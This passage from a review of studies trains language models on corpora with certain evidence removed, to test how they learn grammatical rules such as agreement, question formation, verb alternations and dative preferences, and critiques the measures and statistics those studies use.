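Accuracy on the targeted tests fell by an average of 5.41 points for the LSTMs and 4.62 for the transformers. Patil and colleagues conclude that models can usually learn a grammatical rule from indirect evidence alone. The individual results vary widely, as this selection shows.

| Text removed | Test pair | Sentences removed (%) | LSTM, full corpus (%) | LSTM delta | Transformer, full corpus (%) | Transformer delta |
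|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subjects with a prepositional phrase | "A sketch of lights doesn't/don't appear" | 18.50 | 81.3 | −23.2 | 82.1 | −7.9 |
| Test nouns as subjects (mean of four tests) | "The woman/women cleans every public park" | 11.29 | 86.0 | −3.8 | 86.4 | −6.4 |
| "Any", "ever" and similar words after "only" | "Only/Even Bill would ever complain" | 0.09 | 98.4 | −6.9 | 92.4 | −29.3 |
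| "There are" with "many", "some" and similar words | "There aren't many/all lights darkening" | 1.15 | 96.5 | −16.4 | 95.3 | −12.1 |
| Pronoun subjects of embedded clauses | "Tara thinks that she/herself sounded like Wayne" | 1.54 | 100.0 | −0.1 | 100.0 | −0.8 |
| "At most" and similar phrases in objects | "An/No actor arrived at at most 6 lakes" | 7.29 | 52.6 | −0.2 | 54.5 | +3.9 |
| "Any", "ever" and similar words in questions | "Should I ever join?" / "I should ever join" | 0.01 | 26.8 | −5.0 | 37.0 | −8.2 |
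| Sentences of the type "It's herself who ..." | "It's herself who Karen criticized/criticized Karen" | 0.01 | 30.7 | +5.1 | 39.2 | +2.4 |

The prepositional-phrase filter hurt the LSTMs most, reducing their accuracy from 81.3 to 58.1 per cent. They lost about three quarters of their margin over chance, while the transformers lost about a quarter of theirs. The transformers did better on average only because of this filter. Without it, the mean change would be about −4.1 for the LSTMs and −4.4 for the transformers.

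On "only", the transformers' scores dropped far more than the LSTMs', although the filter removed fewer than one sentence in a thousand. Some phenomena favour the LSTMs and others the transformers, so the comparison of architectures remains open. Patil and colleagues found no significant difference between the two mean deltas and treat the architectures as equally good at this kind of generalisation, even though the transformers had lower perplexity (47.1 against 53.6). But 15 phenomena is a small sample, and their test statistic implies a 95 per cent interval for the difference from about 2 points in the LSTMs' favour to about 4 points in the transformers' favour.

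The study had no control with matched random removal, but the tests that a filter did not target partly serve as one. If filtering had damaged the models generally, scores on those tests would have fallen too. Over all 67 tests and 15 filters, the mean delta was −0.4 for the LSTMs and almost exactly zero for the transformers.

Results on single tests were much less stable. When Patil and colleagues removed questions containing words like "any" and "ever", which made up 0.01 per cent of sentences, the transformers' score on an unrelated test about "there" rose by 16 points. The rise more likely came from chance variation between runs, including which sentences remained after the corpora were cut to equal length, because the removed questions can hardly have caused it. A difference of 4 or 5 points on one test is therefore weak evidence by itself, and the average over all the filters is more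 reliable.

### The floor problem

The last three rows of the table show why small deltas can be hard to interpret. On the "at most" test, the full-corpus models scored 53 and 55 per cent, where guessing gives 50. They had barely learned the distinction, so filtering could hardly lower their scores, and we can't infer anything about indirect evidence from a delta near zero.

Scores below 50 per cent also reflect a preference for the wrong sentence rather than guessing. The full-corpus LSTMs preferred "I should ever join" to "Should I ever join?" in about three pairs out of four, probably because Wikipedia consists almost entirely of statements. Similarly, a 5-point rise on the "herself" test may not reflect better grammar, since the models still chose the wrong sentence most of the time.

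Full-corpus models of both architectures scored below 50 per cent on three of the 31 targeted tests, and those of at least one architecture scored below 60 per cent on four more. If we exclude, for each architecture, the tests on which its full-corpus models scored below 60 per cent, the mean delta changes from −5.4 to about −6.5 for the LSTMs and from −4.6 to about −6.1 for the transformers. Patil and colleagues' main conclusion still holds, but the average loss is somewhat larger than they reported.

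The problem matters more for individual phenomena. Patil and colleagues single out the filter for "at least" and "at most" because accuracy hardly fell, even though they could not say which other text might teach the rule. One of the filter's two tests is the uninformative one in the table. On the other, accuracy fell from 77 to 68 per cent for the LSTMs and from 86 to 80 for the transformers. Both results are still well above chance and support their point, but with one test instead of two.

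Accuracy is also hard to interpret near the top of the scale. On pairs like "Tara thinks that she/herself sounded like Wayne", accuracy stayed at or near 100 per cent after filtering, but the mean log-probability difference between the two sentences fell from 8.3 to less than 5 in both architectures. Patil and colleagues found that filtering generally shrinks this difference, and that accuracy drops only where the difference was small to begin with.

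### Question formation in child-sized corpora

The BLiMP phenomena were convenient to test, but most of them are not central to the dispute over the poverty of the stimulus. The classic case in that dispute is the formation of yes/no questions. From "The dog is barking" and "Is the dog barking?", a learner could conclude that English moves the first auxiliary verb to the front. That rule fails when the subject contains its own auxiliary, as in "The man who did read the book will leave". Moving the first auxiliary gives the ungrammatical "Did the man who read the book will leave?". The correct rule moves the auxiliary of the main clause, which gives "Will the man who did read the book leave?". Only questions with a clause inside the subject distinguish the two rules, and children rarely hear them.

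Warstadt (2022), in *Artificial Neural Networks as Models of Human Language Acquisition*, studied this case by removing such sentences from a model's training text. He explained the reason in a later lecture, *A. Warstadt ILFC seminar talk* (2023). Models trained from scratch only on examples that fit both rules usually adopt the first-auxiliary rule, while models pretrained on ordinary text before training on the same examples usually adopt the correct one. But the ordinary text contains some questions of the decisive kind, so the models might have learned the rule from those. Warstadt pretrained 48 RoBERTa-type models (transformers that learn by filling in missing words) to test whether the decisive sentences make a difference and whether the rest of the text is enough without them. Patil and colleagues regard their results as confirming his for a much wider range of phenomena.

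*A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument* returned to question formation in 2026 with text closer to what children hear. It used corpora of 10, 30 and 50 million words, about three quarters of them transcribed speech, and one of 100 million words without a filtered counterpart. Besides question formation it covered three other phenomena:

- islands, which are parts of a sentence that a question word cannot be moved out of, as in "Who did he trust Jack after seeing?"
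- binding, which governs what words like "herself" can refer to
- the contraction "wanna", which is fine in "When do you wanna laugh?" but not in "Who do you wanna laugh?"

Each corpus of up to 50 million words came in two versions of equal length. One had no direct evidence, and the other had it put back at its natural rate, about 0.2 per cent of sentences for questions and 0.07 per cent for binding. The team trained transformers and LSTMs with three seeds each. The table shows no consistent effect on the transformers' accuracy for the two phenomena that had direct evidence to remove. Binding is split into its two tests.

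| Test | Direct evidence | 10 million words | 30 million words | 50 million words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question formation | Removed | 55.7 | 54.7 | 53.8 |
| | Present | 55.0 | 53.3 | 54.1 |
| Binding: "The boy said the girl likes herself/himself" | Removed | 61.0 | 71.5 | 79.9 |
| | Present | 59.4 | 74.9 | 83.1 |
| Binding: "The boy said the girl's dad likes himself/herself" | Removed | 44.6 | 43.7 | 50.3 |
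| | Present | 47.4 | 39.7 | 41.2 |

The floor problem affects most of this table. On question formation and the second binding test, models with direct evidence scored close to chance or below it, so removing that evidence could not have lowered their scores much. The first binding test is more informative, at least with 30 and 50 million words. There the filtered models scored about 3 points lower, which is no larger than the variation between seeds. This is reasonable evidence that models can learn which noun "herself" refers to in such sentences without the removed examples. For question formation, the experiment leaves Warstadt's second question unanswered.

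More text of the same kind did not help the transformers with questions. They scored 51.9 per cent at 100 million words, even with all direct evidence present. GPT-2 (2019), which trained on 40 gigabytes of text, scored 78.7 per cent, and GPT-5.4 chose the right sentence more than 96 per cent of the time when asked directly. In an earlier study, children aged about four and a half to six formed such questions correctly 80 per cent of the time. The procedures differ too much for an exact comparison, but small models need more text than children do to learn this rule.

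The clearest apparent effect of filtering concerned "wanna". Transformers scored higher on it with the filtered corpora at every size, for example 77.7 against 64.9 per cent at 10 million words. *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument* explains this by a higher share of "wanna" among the remaining questions, but the filter removed too few questions to explain the gain. It removed about 0.22 per cent of all sentences. Even if only one sentence in ten were a question, that would raise the share of "wanna" among questions by just over 2 per cent of its former value, for example from 1.00 to 1.02 per cent. The LSTMs showed the opposite effect, scoring lower on "wanna" with the filtered corpora at every size.

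Chance is a better explanation, because each comparison involves only a few models. The statistical analysis used 148,500 judgements per architecture, but they came from 33 models that each judged the same 4,500 pairs. Only nine models per architecture were trained on a filtered corpus, and the transformers' scores on "wanna" had a standard deviation of up to 14 points between seeds of the same condition. Counting each judgement as a separate observation makes the differences in the comparisons look more certain than they are.

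### The objection from sentences with two gaps

Lan, Chemla and Katzir (2026), in *Large Language Models and the Argument from the Poverty of the Stimulus*, use language models to argue for the opposite conclusion. They write that the poverty argument's weak point has always been that nobody could say how much a learner might extract from the available text. Neural networks offer a way to measure this. If a network without built-in grammar is trained on at least as much text as a child receives and still fails to learn something that every child learns, the text was not enough, and children must start with some knowledge of their own.

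The test cases are sentences with two gaps. In "the book that Anna bought and Max read", neither verb is followed by an object, and "the book" is understood as the object of both. Linguists call this across-the-board movement. Filling only one of the gaps gives "the book that Anna bought and Max read a magazine", which English speakers reject. A related construction, the parasitic gap, appears in "Which report did you file without reading?", where the gap after "reading" is possible only because there is also one after "file".

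Howitt, Nair and colleagues (2024), in *Generalizations across filler-gap dependencies in neural language models*, summarise results from a version of Lan and colleagues' work that was public in 2024. Pretrained models did poorly on both types of sentence. When Lan and colleagues added examples of these sentences to a model's training text, its preferences aligned with human ones.

This second result rules out an inability to represent the pattern as the cause of the failure, since the networks can learn it from examples. The models lacked either evidence or a way of using the evidence they had. Lan and colleagues' argument holds only if the evidence is insufficient for every learner without built-in grammar, and experiments on a few architectures cannot establish that. *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument* leaves the same two possibilities open for the phenomena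 it studies. Either the input contains more structure than current models can exploit, or people rely on something besides statistical learning.

If a single network learns a rule from a corpus, that refutes the claim that every learner without built-in grammar needs more than that corpus. One network's failure is weaker evidence because another network might still succeed, but the evidence grows stronger as more kinds of general learner fail on the same text. Success by a much larger model would not show that a child's input is enough to learn the rule, because such models read thousands of times more text than a child hears.

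Successes on other phenomena also do not refute Lan and colleagues, because the poverty-of-the-stimulus argument applies to each phenomenon separately. A corpus may contain enough evidence to learn how "herself" is used but too little to learn parasitic gaps. Removal experiments cannot help with the harder cases until some model of suitable size has learned them from an unfiltered corpus.

Howitt and colleagues added text instead of removing it, to test how far evidence from one construction helps a model with others. Linguists hold that several constructions share a pattern in which a phrase at the front belongs to a gap further on, as in "It is these snacks that Mary bought", "These snacks, Mary bought" and "I know what Mary bought". The team gave extra sentences of the first type to an LSTM that others had trained on 90 million tokens of Wikipedia. If the model had learned the shared pattern,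 its performance on the other types should have improved as well. Howitt and colleagues conclude that it relied instead on superficial properties of each construction. Sentences that a linguist would consider relevant evidence may therefore not help a model much, so choosing the candidates by hand is risky.

### Finding indirect evidence with influence functions

Dai and colleagues chose candidate sentences using influence functions, which estimate how a trained model would change if one sentence had been missing from training, without retraining the model. They rebuilt Patil and colleagues' transformer and Wikipedia sample, trained five models on the full corpus, and ranked the 2.4 million training sentences separately for each phenomenon.

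Their estimate starts from a measure *f* of the model's performance, here a loss that is high when the model prefers the wrong sentences. For training sentence *i*, it is:

*f* without sentence *i* − *f* with it ≈ (1 ÷ *N*) × *q*ᵀ*H*⁻¹*g*ᵢ

*N* is the number of training sentences. The vector *g*ᵢ is the gradient of the model's prediction error on sentence *i*, or how fast that error changes as each parameter changes. The vector *q* is the gradient of the measure *f*. The Hessian matrix *H* describes how sharply the average error over the corpus curves around the trained parameters.

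The formula follows from three steps. At the end of ideal training, the sentences' pulls on the parameters cancel out, so removing sentence *i* first leaves a net pull of size *g*ᵢ ÷ *N*. Second, the parameters move until the pulls balance again. *H*⁻¹ converts the net pull into the distance they move, which is longer where the error surface is flatter. Third, multiplying this movement by *q* gives the change in *f*. A large positive value means the model would do worse on the test without the sentence.

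Accuracy cannot serve as *f*, because it jumps when a pair flips from wrong to right and is flat everywhere else, so it has no useful gradient. Dai and colleagues used a smooth substitute:

loss on a pair = −log σ(*m*), where *m* is the pair's log-probability difference

The function σ(*m*) = 1 ÷ (1 + *e*⁻ᵐ) turns the margin *m* into a number between 0 and 1. The gradient of this loss weights each pair by σ(−*m*). The weight is 0.5 for a pair in which the model favours neither sentence (*m* = 0) and 0.018 for a pair it gets right by a margin of 4. The ranking therefore favours sentences that affect pairs the model gets wrong or barely gets right.

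The exact calculation is impossible for a network with 67 million parameters, because *H* would have 67 million rows and columns. Dai and colleagues used an established approximation called EK-FAC. They also divided each score by a measure of the size of the sentence's gradient, so that a few very unusual sentences would not fill the top of the list. The formula assumes that training has reached the single lowest point of a bowl-shaped error surface, which is not true of neural networks. The scores are therefore treated as a way to rank sentences, and retraining without the top-ranked sentences tests the ranking.

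### Retraining without the highest-ranked sentences

For each phenomenon and each of the five models, Dai and colleagues set aside all sentences that matched Patil and colleagues' filter. They took the 60,000 highest-ranked of the remaining sentences, about 2.5 per cent of the corpus, as the indirect evidence. They then trained a new model without those 60,000 sentences, starting from the same initial parameters and keeping the same sentence order. As a control, they instead removed 60,000 random sentences with the same lengths and similarly common words. They used one part of the BLiMP pairs to rank the sentences and another for the final test.

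In all 75 comparisons, removing the indirect evidence lowered accuracy more than the matched random removal did. Averaged over the five models, the extra loss ranged from 3.2 to 44.4 points, with a median of 12.

| Phenomenon | Full corpus (%) | After matched random removal (%) | After removal of indirect evidence (%) | Extra loss (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the test nouns | 92.6 | 93.1 | 89.9 | 3.2 |
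| "There are" with "many", "some" and similar words | 96.4 | 96.8 | 92.4 | 4.4 |
| Agreement across a prepositional phrase | 90.1 | 90.1 | 80.4 | 9.7 |
| "Any" and "ever" in questions | 31.0 | 33.0 | 3.7 | 29.3 |
| "At least" and "at most" | 74.6 | 72.5 | 40.1 | 32.4 |
| "Any" and "ever" after "only" | 81.9 | 83.9 | 42.0 | 41.9 |
| "It's herself who ..." | 55.4 | 50.7 | 6.3 | 44.4 |

Most of the very large losses occurred where the full-corpus models were weak. The median extra loss was about 8 points for the eight phenomena on which those models scored above 80 per cent, and about 29 points for the other seven. When a model's margins are small, a slight shift in probabilities reverses its preference in many pairs, and the ranking was designed to find the sentences responsible for those margins.

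The final scores also suggest that something besides grammar had changed. A model that had only lost a rule might fall to about 50 per cent, but on "It's herself who ..." the models fell to 6 per cent, choosing the wrong sentence almost every time. Dai and colleagues acknowledge that, where the models had not learned a phenomenon well, the removal may have shifted their preference for one of the test's sentence frames. The 44-point loss is therefore poor evidence about how models learn the grammar of "herself". The losses of 3 to 12 points on well-learned phenomena are easier to interpret.

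The result for "only" is an exception, since the models had scored fairly well on that rule and still lost 42 points. When Patil and colleagues removed very little direct evidence for the rule, their transformers lost 29 points on one of its two tests. The drops after these two different removals indicate that the transformers' grasp of the rule was fragile, even though their scores had looked solid.

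For five phenomena, Dai and colleagues also removed 60,000 sentences of direct evidence, which did less harm than removing the indirect evidence. Accuracy on agreement across a prepositional phrase, for example, stayed at 90 per cent. This does not mean that models learn more from indirect evidence, because the team picked the direct examples at random but chose the indirect ones for having the greatest influence. They also left many direct examples in the corpus. The 60,000 sentences were only 13 per cent of the direct evidence for prepositional phrases, and at most 87 per cent for any of the five phenomena.

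Patil and colleagues' complete removals allow a rough comparison of direct and indirect evidence, since they used the same architecture and corpus as Dai and colleagues. For four of the five phenomena, Patil and colleagues' transformers lost between 6 and 10 points without any direct evidence, and Dai and colleagues' models lost between 3 and 12 extra points without the 60,000 indirect sentences. The fifth phenomenon, "at least" and "at most", is the one with test scores near chance. These figures don't clearly show that either kind of evidence matters more. A fair experiment would remove equal numbers of the most influential sentences of each kind.

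The sentences ranked as highly influential resemble the test pairs mostly in grammar rather than vocabulary. When Dai and colleagues removed the 60,000 sentences whose words best matched the test, accuracy hardly changed for most phenomena. For the 11 phenomena where they could measure it, the influential sentences matched part of the filter's structural description at a median of 4.7 times the rate of random sentences. One of them, "Several of ESPN's personalities also portray themselves", supports test pairs such as "A lot of actresses that thought about Alice healed themselves/herself". In both, the word ending in "-selves" agrees with a subject several words back, but only the test sentence has a relative clause in between.

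Related phenomena also share some of the sentences that serve as evidence for them. Two phenomena from the same BLiMP category, such as agreement or binding, shared 11.7 per cent of their indirect evidence on average, compared with 5.8 per cent for two from different categories. The largest overlap, 38 per cent, was between agreement of "these" with the noun right after it ("these books") and the same agreement with an adjective in between ("these gray books"). Removing the evidence for either one lowered the score on the other by about 8 points.

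The boundary between direct and indirect evidence still comes from hand-written filters. The filters that target words count a sentence with "those products" as indirect evidence for "those horses" only because "products" is not on the list of test nouns. The boundary also depends on the parser. The filter for passives marked 2.7 per cent of the corpus in the original study, but 4.3 per cent with a newer version of the same parser and slightly different preparation of the text. Dai and colleagues did not check a sample of the top 60,000 sentences by hand, so some of them may be direct examples that the filter missed.

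Their retrained models were also trained on all the direct evidence, so the experiment shows that indirect evidence contributes to what a model learns even when direct examples are available. Patil and colleagues removed the direct examples and measured how much a model can learn without them. Neither team removed both kinds of evidence together, which would test whether the sentences identified by the influence scores keep accuracy up once the direct examples are gone.

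## Removing the evidence behind rival explanations of verb use

English speakers say both "The water boiled" and "Dad boiled the water", but they reject "Mom laughed the baby" even though "The baby laughed" is fine. Young children produce sentences like "Mom laughed the baby" for a while and later stop, although adults rarely correct their grammar systematically.

English speakers can't be rejecting sentences like "One hour was lasted by the meeting" just because they have never heard them. *Manipulating language models' training data to study syntactic constraint learning* (Leong and Linzen, 2026) gives the example of "defenestrate", which few people have ever heard in the passive. Speakers still accept "The editor was defenestrated by the writer". A learner therefore has to distinguish forms that are missing by chance from forms that are missing because speakers avoid them. Linguists call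 this problem Baker's paradox.

### Entrenchment and preemption

Two long-standing explanations rely on indirect negative evidence. According to the entrenchment hypothesis, every use of a verb in a familiar pattern counts against using it in an unattested one. "The baby laughed", "she laughed at me" and "he made me laugh" would all make "Mom laughed the baby" less acceptable. According to the preemption hypothesis, only near-synonymous alternatives count, such as "Mom made the baby laugh", because a speaker who says this could have said "Mom laughed the baby" but chose not to. Sentences like "Mom made the baby laugh" are called periphrastic causatives, or causatives for short, and can also use "let", "get" or "have".

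Preemption and entrenchment are hard to separate in studies of people. Every sentence that contributes to preemption also contributes to entrenchment, so a verb's counts for the two tend to be correlated. Researchers also have to take these counts from public text collections, because nobody has a record of everything a participant has heard. With a language model, they can remove one kind of evidence and leave the other.

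### Removing "made me laugh"

Wang and colleagues did this with the 26 million words of conversation between children and caregivers in CHILDES. They tested six verbs that normally take no object: "go", "laugh", "cry", "sleep", "sneeze" and "smile". For each verb, they trained five models without its causative uses and five without an equal number of its other uses. The removals were small, ranging from 15 of the 724 uses of "smile" to 1,295 of the 316,515 uses of "go".

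Wang and colleagues then measured the probability that the models assigned to 100 unacceptable sentences per verb, such as "Tommy laughed Mary". If causatives have a special role in blocking these sentences, models trained without causatives should assign them higher probability. For most of the verbs, models trained without causatives such as "made me laugh" instead assigned the unacceptable sentences lower probability than models trained with them.

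Their explanation is that the models treated causatives as evidence for the unacceptable form. Verbs such as "boil" occur both in "She boiled the water" and in "She got the water to boil". A model could learn from them that a verb found in one pattern can also appear in the other, so "made me laugh" would make "laughed me" more likely. Earlier removal experiments found the same kind of transfer between related constructions, but in those experiments it helped the models accept correct forms.

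The result is less certain for "sneeze" and "smile". In the main experiment, Wang and colleagues reduced every word to its base form, so that "laughed" and "laughing" both counted as "laugh". When they repeated the experiment with ordinary inflected text, the effects for "sneeze" and "smile" changed direction and favoured preemption. These verbs also had the fewest causatives to remove, 31 and 15.

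Next, the team removed the causatives of all verbs at once, 7,452 in total, and compared the resulting models with models trained without 7,452 other verb uses chosen at random. This time, the models trained without the causatives tended to assign higher probability to the unacceptable sentences, as preemption predicts, but the effect was weak.

Wang and colleagues suggest that the direction changed because removing every causative also removes the evidence linking the two patterns, so causatives can no longer make "laughed me" more likely. But this explains why the reversed effect would disappear, not why an effect in favour of preemption would replace it.

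A further experiment makes weak preemption across verbs more plausible. The team removed only the causatives of 174 intransitive verbs, which were 4,675 of the 7,452 causatives. Sentences like "She got the water to boil" stayed in the corpus, so the models could still learn the link. Even so, the effect was usually almost as strong as before, although it was negative for "laugh". Causatives of verbs like "cry" and "sleep" may therefore help to block the unacceptable use of other intransitive verbs.

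Wang and colleagues also followed the full-corpus models during training. For every batch that contained a causative of one of the verbs, they measured how surprising the test sentences were to the model just before and just after it trained on that batch. Under preemption, a batch with "made me laugh" should make "Tommy made Mary laugh" less surprising and "Tommy laughed Mary" more surprising. Instead, the two sentences' surprisal usually changed in the same direction, and by correlated amounts.

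This correlation fits the idea that the models linked the two patterns, but it may have a simpler explanation. The two test sentences share most of their words, so a batch that makes "laugh" or "Mary" more probable will make both sentences less surprising, whatever construction the batch contains. Comparing these batches with batches that contain only other uses of the same verb would show how much of the correlation comes from the causatives. The removal experiment is better evidence because it includes such a comparison.

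### How the choice of measure can reverse the conclusion

*Do Language Models Know What Not to Say?* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) reports causal evidence that language models show preemption. Its main examples are verbs like "donate", which allows "donated the books to the library" but not "donated the library the books". Guo, Wu and Yiu fine-tuned the smallest GPT-2 model (2019), which has 124 million parameters, by training the finished model a little further on new text. They then subtracted the model's surprisal for the conventional form from its surprisal for the unconventional one, where higher surprisal means the model gives the text a lower probability.

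When Guo and colleagues tripled the frequency of the conventional form for ten verbs, the difference grew by 0.73 bits per word. Making the two forms equally frequent reduced it by 0.43 bits, and tripling the unconventional form reduced it by 0.29. They argue that a model that only tracked frequency would respond equally strongly in both directions, so the larger effect of the conventional form suggests that this form inhibits the unconventional one. They acknowledge that the asymmetry could also arise because the original training text already favoured the conventional form.

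Wang and colleagues object that the difference includes the form whose frequency the experimenters changed. The invented figures below show how this can reverse a conclusion. They give the average surprisal per token for a model trained with causatives and a model trained without them.

| | Causatives kept | Causatives removed |
|---|---|---|
| "Tommy laughed Mary" | 6.0 | 6.2 |
| "Tommy made Mary laugh" | 4.0 | 4.8 |
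| Difference | 2.0 | 1.4 |

When the corpus includes causatives, the model finds both sentences less surprising. The unacceptable "Tommy laughed Mary" becomes less surprising by 0.2, as the first row shows, and "Tommy made Mary laugh" by 0.8. The gap between them therefore widens from 1.4 to 2.0, but this doesn't show that causatives help the model reject "Tommy laughed Mary".

This happened with real models when Wang and colleagues applied the difference measure to their own results. "Go", "laugh" and "sneeze" appeared to show preemption, even though the unacceptable sentences, measured alone, were more probable when the causatives were present.

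The increase of 0.73 bits is open to the same doubt, because we cannot tell from it whether the unconventional form became more surprising, as preemption requires. The increase would be the same if fine-tuning made the conventional form 0.90 bits less surprising and the unconventional form 0.17 bits less surprising, even though the latter change is the opposite of preemption.

The problem also affects a comparison that Guo and colleagues made without fine-tuning. They matched 20 verbs that have one dominant alternative form with 20 equally frequent verbs that have none. In Llama-2-7B (2023), the average difference was 2.36 bits for the verbs with a dominant alternative and 0.91 bits for the others. But a dominant form is by definition common, so a model will assign it a higher probability, and this alone would increase the difference.

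The difference is still useful for predicting which of two forms a speaker will prefer. Guo and colleagues found that, in Llama-2-7B, it correlated at 0.79 with human preferences across 80 verbs. It is much less useful for identifying what taught the model to avoid a form. Guo and colleagues also accept that fine-tuning is a weaker test of learning than controlled rearing, since it starts from a model that already has the preference.

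### Verbs that resist the passive

Leong and Linzen compared an explanation based on frequency with one based on meaning. Verbs like "last" rarely occur in the passive, which would teach learners to avoid using them that way, according to the entrenchment hypothesis. These verbs also describe events that don't affect the object. A meeting that lasts an hour does nothing to the hour, whereas a boy who drops a cup affects the cup. According to the affectedness hypothesis, learners accept a passive to the extent that the verb describes an effect on its object.

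The researchers first asked English speakers to rate active and passive sentences with 28 verbs on a scale from 0 to 100. After excluding participants who misjudged too many control sentences, they had ratings from 60 people. They called the difference between a verb's active and passive ratings its passive drop. The drop averaged 61.9 points for "last", "take" and "require", but only 8.9 for ordinary verbs like "hit" and "drop". It averaged only 8.4 for "emit" and similar verbs, although linguists had described them as resisting the passive.

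Leong and Linzen then trained five models on 100 million words of web text and calculated the passive drop from log probabilities. Across the 28 verbs, the models' drops correlated with the human ones at 0.91, compared with 0.68 for a model that used only counts of three-word sequences. On an older and noisier set of ratings for 475 verbs, the five models' correlation was only 0.42, so their agreement with people is well established only for the smaller set.

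To test the role of frequency, Leong and Linzen removed sentences from the corpus so that ordinary verbs were as rare in the passive, relative to the active, as resistant ones. For "drop", they kept 3,253 of 3,279 active sentences and 18 of 1,146 passive ones, which matched the ratio for "last" of about 181 to 1. They did this for 12 pairs of verbs and trained five models for each pair. In every pair, the ordinary verb's passive drop (the fall in log-probability from active to passive) grew by 2 to 4 points, but in most cases it did not reach the level of the resistant verb. They conclude that frequency is one source of evidence but not the only one.

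Passives that the filter missed may partly explain the remaining gap. In a check of 500 likely passives, the filter failed to label 24, or 4.8 per cent. At that rate, it would have left about 58 passives of "drop" in the corpus besides the 18 kept on purpose, and the true ratio would have been nearer 43 to 1. The models could have learned from these sentences that "drop" can be used in the passive.

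The experiment also tests something slightly different from entrenchment. Nearly all the removed sentences were passives, which are direct evidence that a verb can be used in the passive. Removing them would make the passive less probable even if active sentences did not count against it. To test whether active sentences discourage the passive, an experimenter has to vary the number of active sentences.

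To test the role of meaning, Leong and Linzen put resistant verbs into active sentences that had contained ordinary verbs, so that, for example, a pilot "lasted" a bomb into the water. They replaced 30 or 70 per cent of a resistant verb's active transitive uses in this way and kept the total number of those uses constant. The verb's passive drop fell by an average of 1.25 points at 30 per cent and 2.53 points at 70 per cent, compared with less than 0.2 points for unaltered verbs.

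"Cost" and "resemble" showed this effect consistently, but "last" did not, possibly because most uses of "last" have no object, as in "expect it to last", so even the larger replacement changed only 9 per cent of its uses. The effect on the other two verbs shows that a verb's typical subjects and objects influence whether a model accepts it in the passive, but not that affectedness is the reason. A verb that is put in the contexts of "drop" becomes similar to "drop" in many ways, any of which may have led the model to extend the passive to it.

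In the last experiment, Leong and Linzen added an invented verb to the corpus in up to 2,000 active sentences and never in the passive. GPT-4o (2024) wrote the sentences with real verbs, which the invented verb then replaced. Half of the conditions used sentences whose object is strongly affected, like "The thief robbed the jewelry store", and half used sentences whose object is not, like "The property bordered the national park".

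The invented verb's passive drop grew as the verb appeared in more active sentences. Leong and Linzen regard this as support for entrenchment, but the passive drop measures the difference between the active and the passive, and the experiment changed only the frequency of the active. With more active sentences in the corpus, test sentences with the verb became *more* probable in both forms, and the drop grew because the active sentences gained more.

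The passive's probability alone would not settle the matter either, because a word becomes more probable to a model the more often it appears in its training data. Wang and colleagues could rely on the probability of the unacceptable form because they had kept each verb's total frequency equal. A similar control here would compare the effect of training on 1,000 active transitive sentences with that of training on 1,000 uses of the invented verb in some other pattern. If the passive were less probable after the active sentences, those sentences would have discouraged it. This result would still not distinguish entrenchment from preemption, because an active sentence is the closest alternative to a passive one.

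The result for meaning went against the affectedness hypothesis. The invented verb should have been easier to use in the passive after appearing with strongly affected objects, but its passive drop was slightly larger in that condition. Leong and Linzen nevertheless count the result as support for the hypothesis in their discussion. The effect was barely significant (*p* = 0.049), and they tested each group of models on different sentences, with either strongly or weakly affected objects to match its training. The difference could come from the test sentences, so it is poor evidence for or against the hypothesis. The evidence that meaning plays a role therefore comes mainly from "cost" and "resemble" in the experiment with altered sentences.

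### "Gave her the book" and "gave the book to her"

Sometimes both forms are acceptable but speakers prefer one. English speakers tend to put shorter phrases first, so they prefer "She gave it to the boy who signed up for class" to "She gave the boy who signed up for class it". A model could learn this preference from sentences with "give" and similar verbs, which linguists call datives, or from the same tendency in English generally. Yao, Weissweiler and colleagues (2025) tested both possibilities in *Both Direct and Indirect Evidence Contribute to Dative Alternation Preferences*.

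They trained models with about 125 million parameters on 88 million words from BabyLM, using three seeds for each version of the corpus. In one version, every dative appeared in both forms, so datives gave no evidence of a length preference. In another, every dative was switched to its other form. A third version had no datives, and a fourth also lacked related patterns such as "sprayed the wall with the paint".

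The table shows a correlation and a slope, which both measure how a model's preference for "gave her the book" depends on the length of the recipient ("her") relative to the thing given ("the book"). Negative values mean that the models prefer to put the shorter phrase first. The correlation comes from the best of the three models, and the slope comes from a statistical analysis of all three.

| Datives in the corpus | Correlation | Slope |
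|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | −0.43 | −0.174 |
| Each in both forms | −0.33 | −0.081 |
| Each in the opposite form | 0.03 | −0.012 |
| Removed | −0.24 | −0.048 |
| Removed with related patterns | −0.22 | −0.056 |

Models trained without datives still preferred short phrases first, so they must have learned some of the preference from other text. The size of that share depends on the measure. When Yao and colleagues removed the datives, the correlation between length and preference fell by a bit less than half, but the slope fell by almost three quarters. The correlation measures how consistently preference follows length. The slope measures how much the preference changes with length, so it is the better guide to the preference's strength, and it suggests that direct evidence contributed most of it.

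When every dative had the opposite form, the preference nearly disappeared. It did not reverse, which also suggests that the rest of the corpus supported the usual preference.

As in other removal experiments, some of the target may have remained. Yao and colleagues checked 4,000 supposedly dative-free utterances by hand and found one dative, which implies about 2,250 in the 9 million utterances they kept. To offset these, they added 2,250 datives in the opposite form to the corpora in which they had balanced or removed the datives. This figure is the most likely value, although they describe it as a conservative upper limit. With only one case found, the 95 per cent interval extends to about 12,500. That would be far more than the added datives could offset, but less than a fifth of the 66,822 datives in the unchanged corpus.

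In the second experiment, Yao and colleagues changed the suspected source directly by rearranging the phrases in every sentence of the corpus without datives or related patterns by length. In the long-first version, a sentence about eating a melon became "from the shop the melon green eat to uses a fork he". They tested the models on ordinary English datives. The slope was −0.064 after training on short-first text, −0.017 after random ordering and 0.010 after long-first ordering. It was 0.055 after training on a fourth corpus, which put long phrases first and each phrase's main word last, as some languages do.

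The models' preference in datives therefore followed the order of phrases in the rest of their training text. Poor learning from scrambled sentences does not explain this, because the long-first models had a weaker short-first preference than the random-order models even though they were better at predicting text ordered like their own training text. The program also reordered any datives that the filter had missed, so direct evidence from those datives may account for a little of the trend.

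Yao and colleagues found no such general effect for a second known tendency, to mention people and animals before things. Instead, the models' preferences depended on the verb. For example, they favoured "write me a letter" but also "leave it to me".

### When results on models can be applied to children

In *A systematic framework for generating novel experimental hypotheses from language models*, Misra and Kim propose using language models the way biologists use animal models. An experiment on a language model can suggest a hypothesis about children, which researchers must then test on children. This is most useful when there are too many possible experiments to run with real participants.

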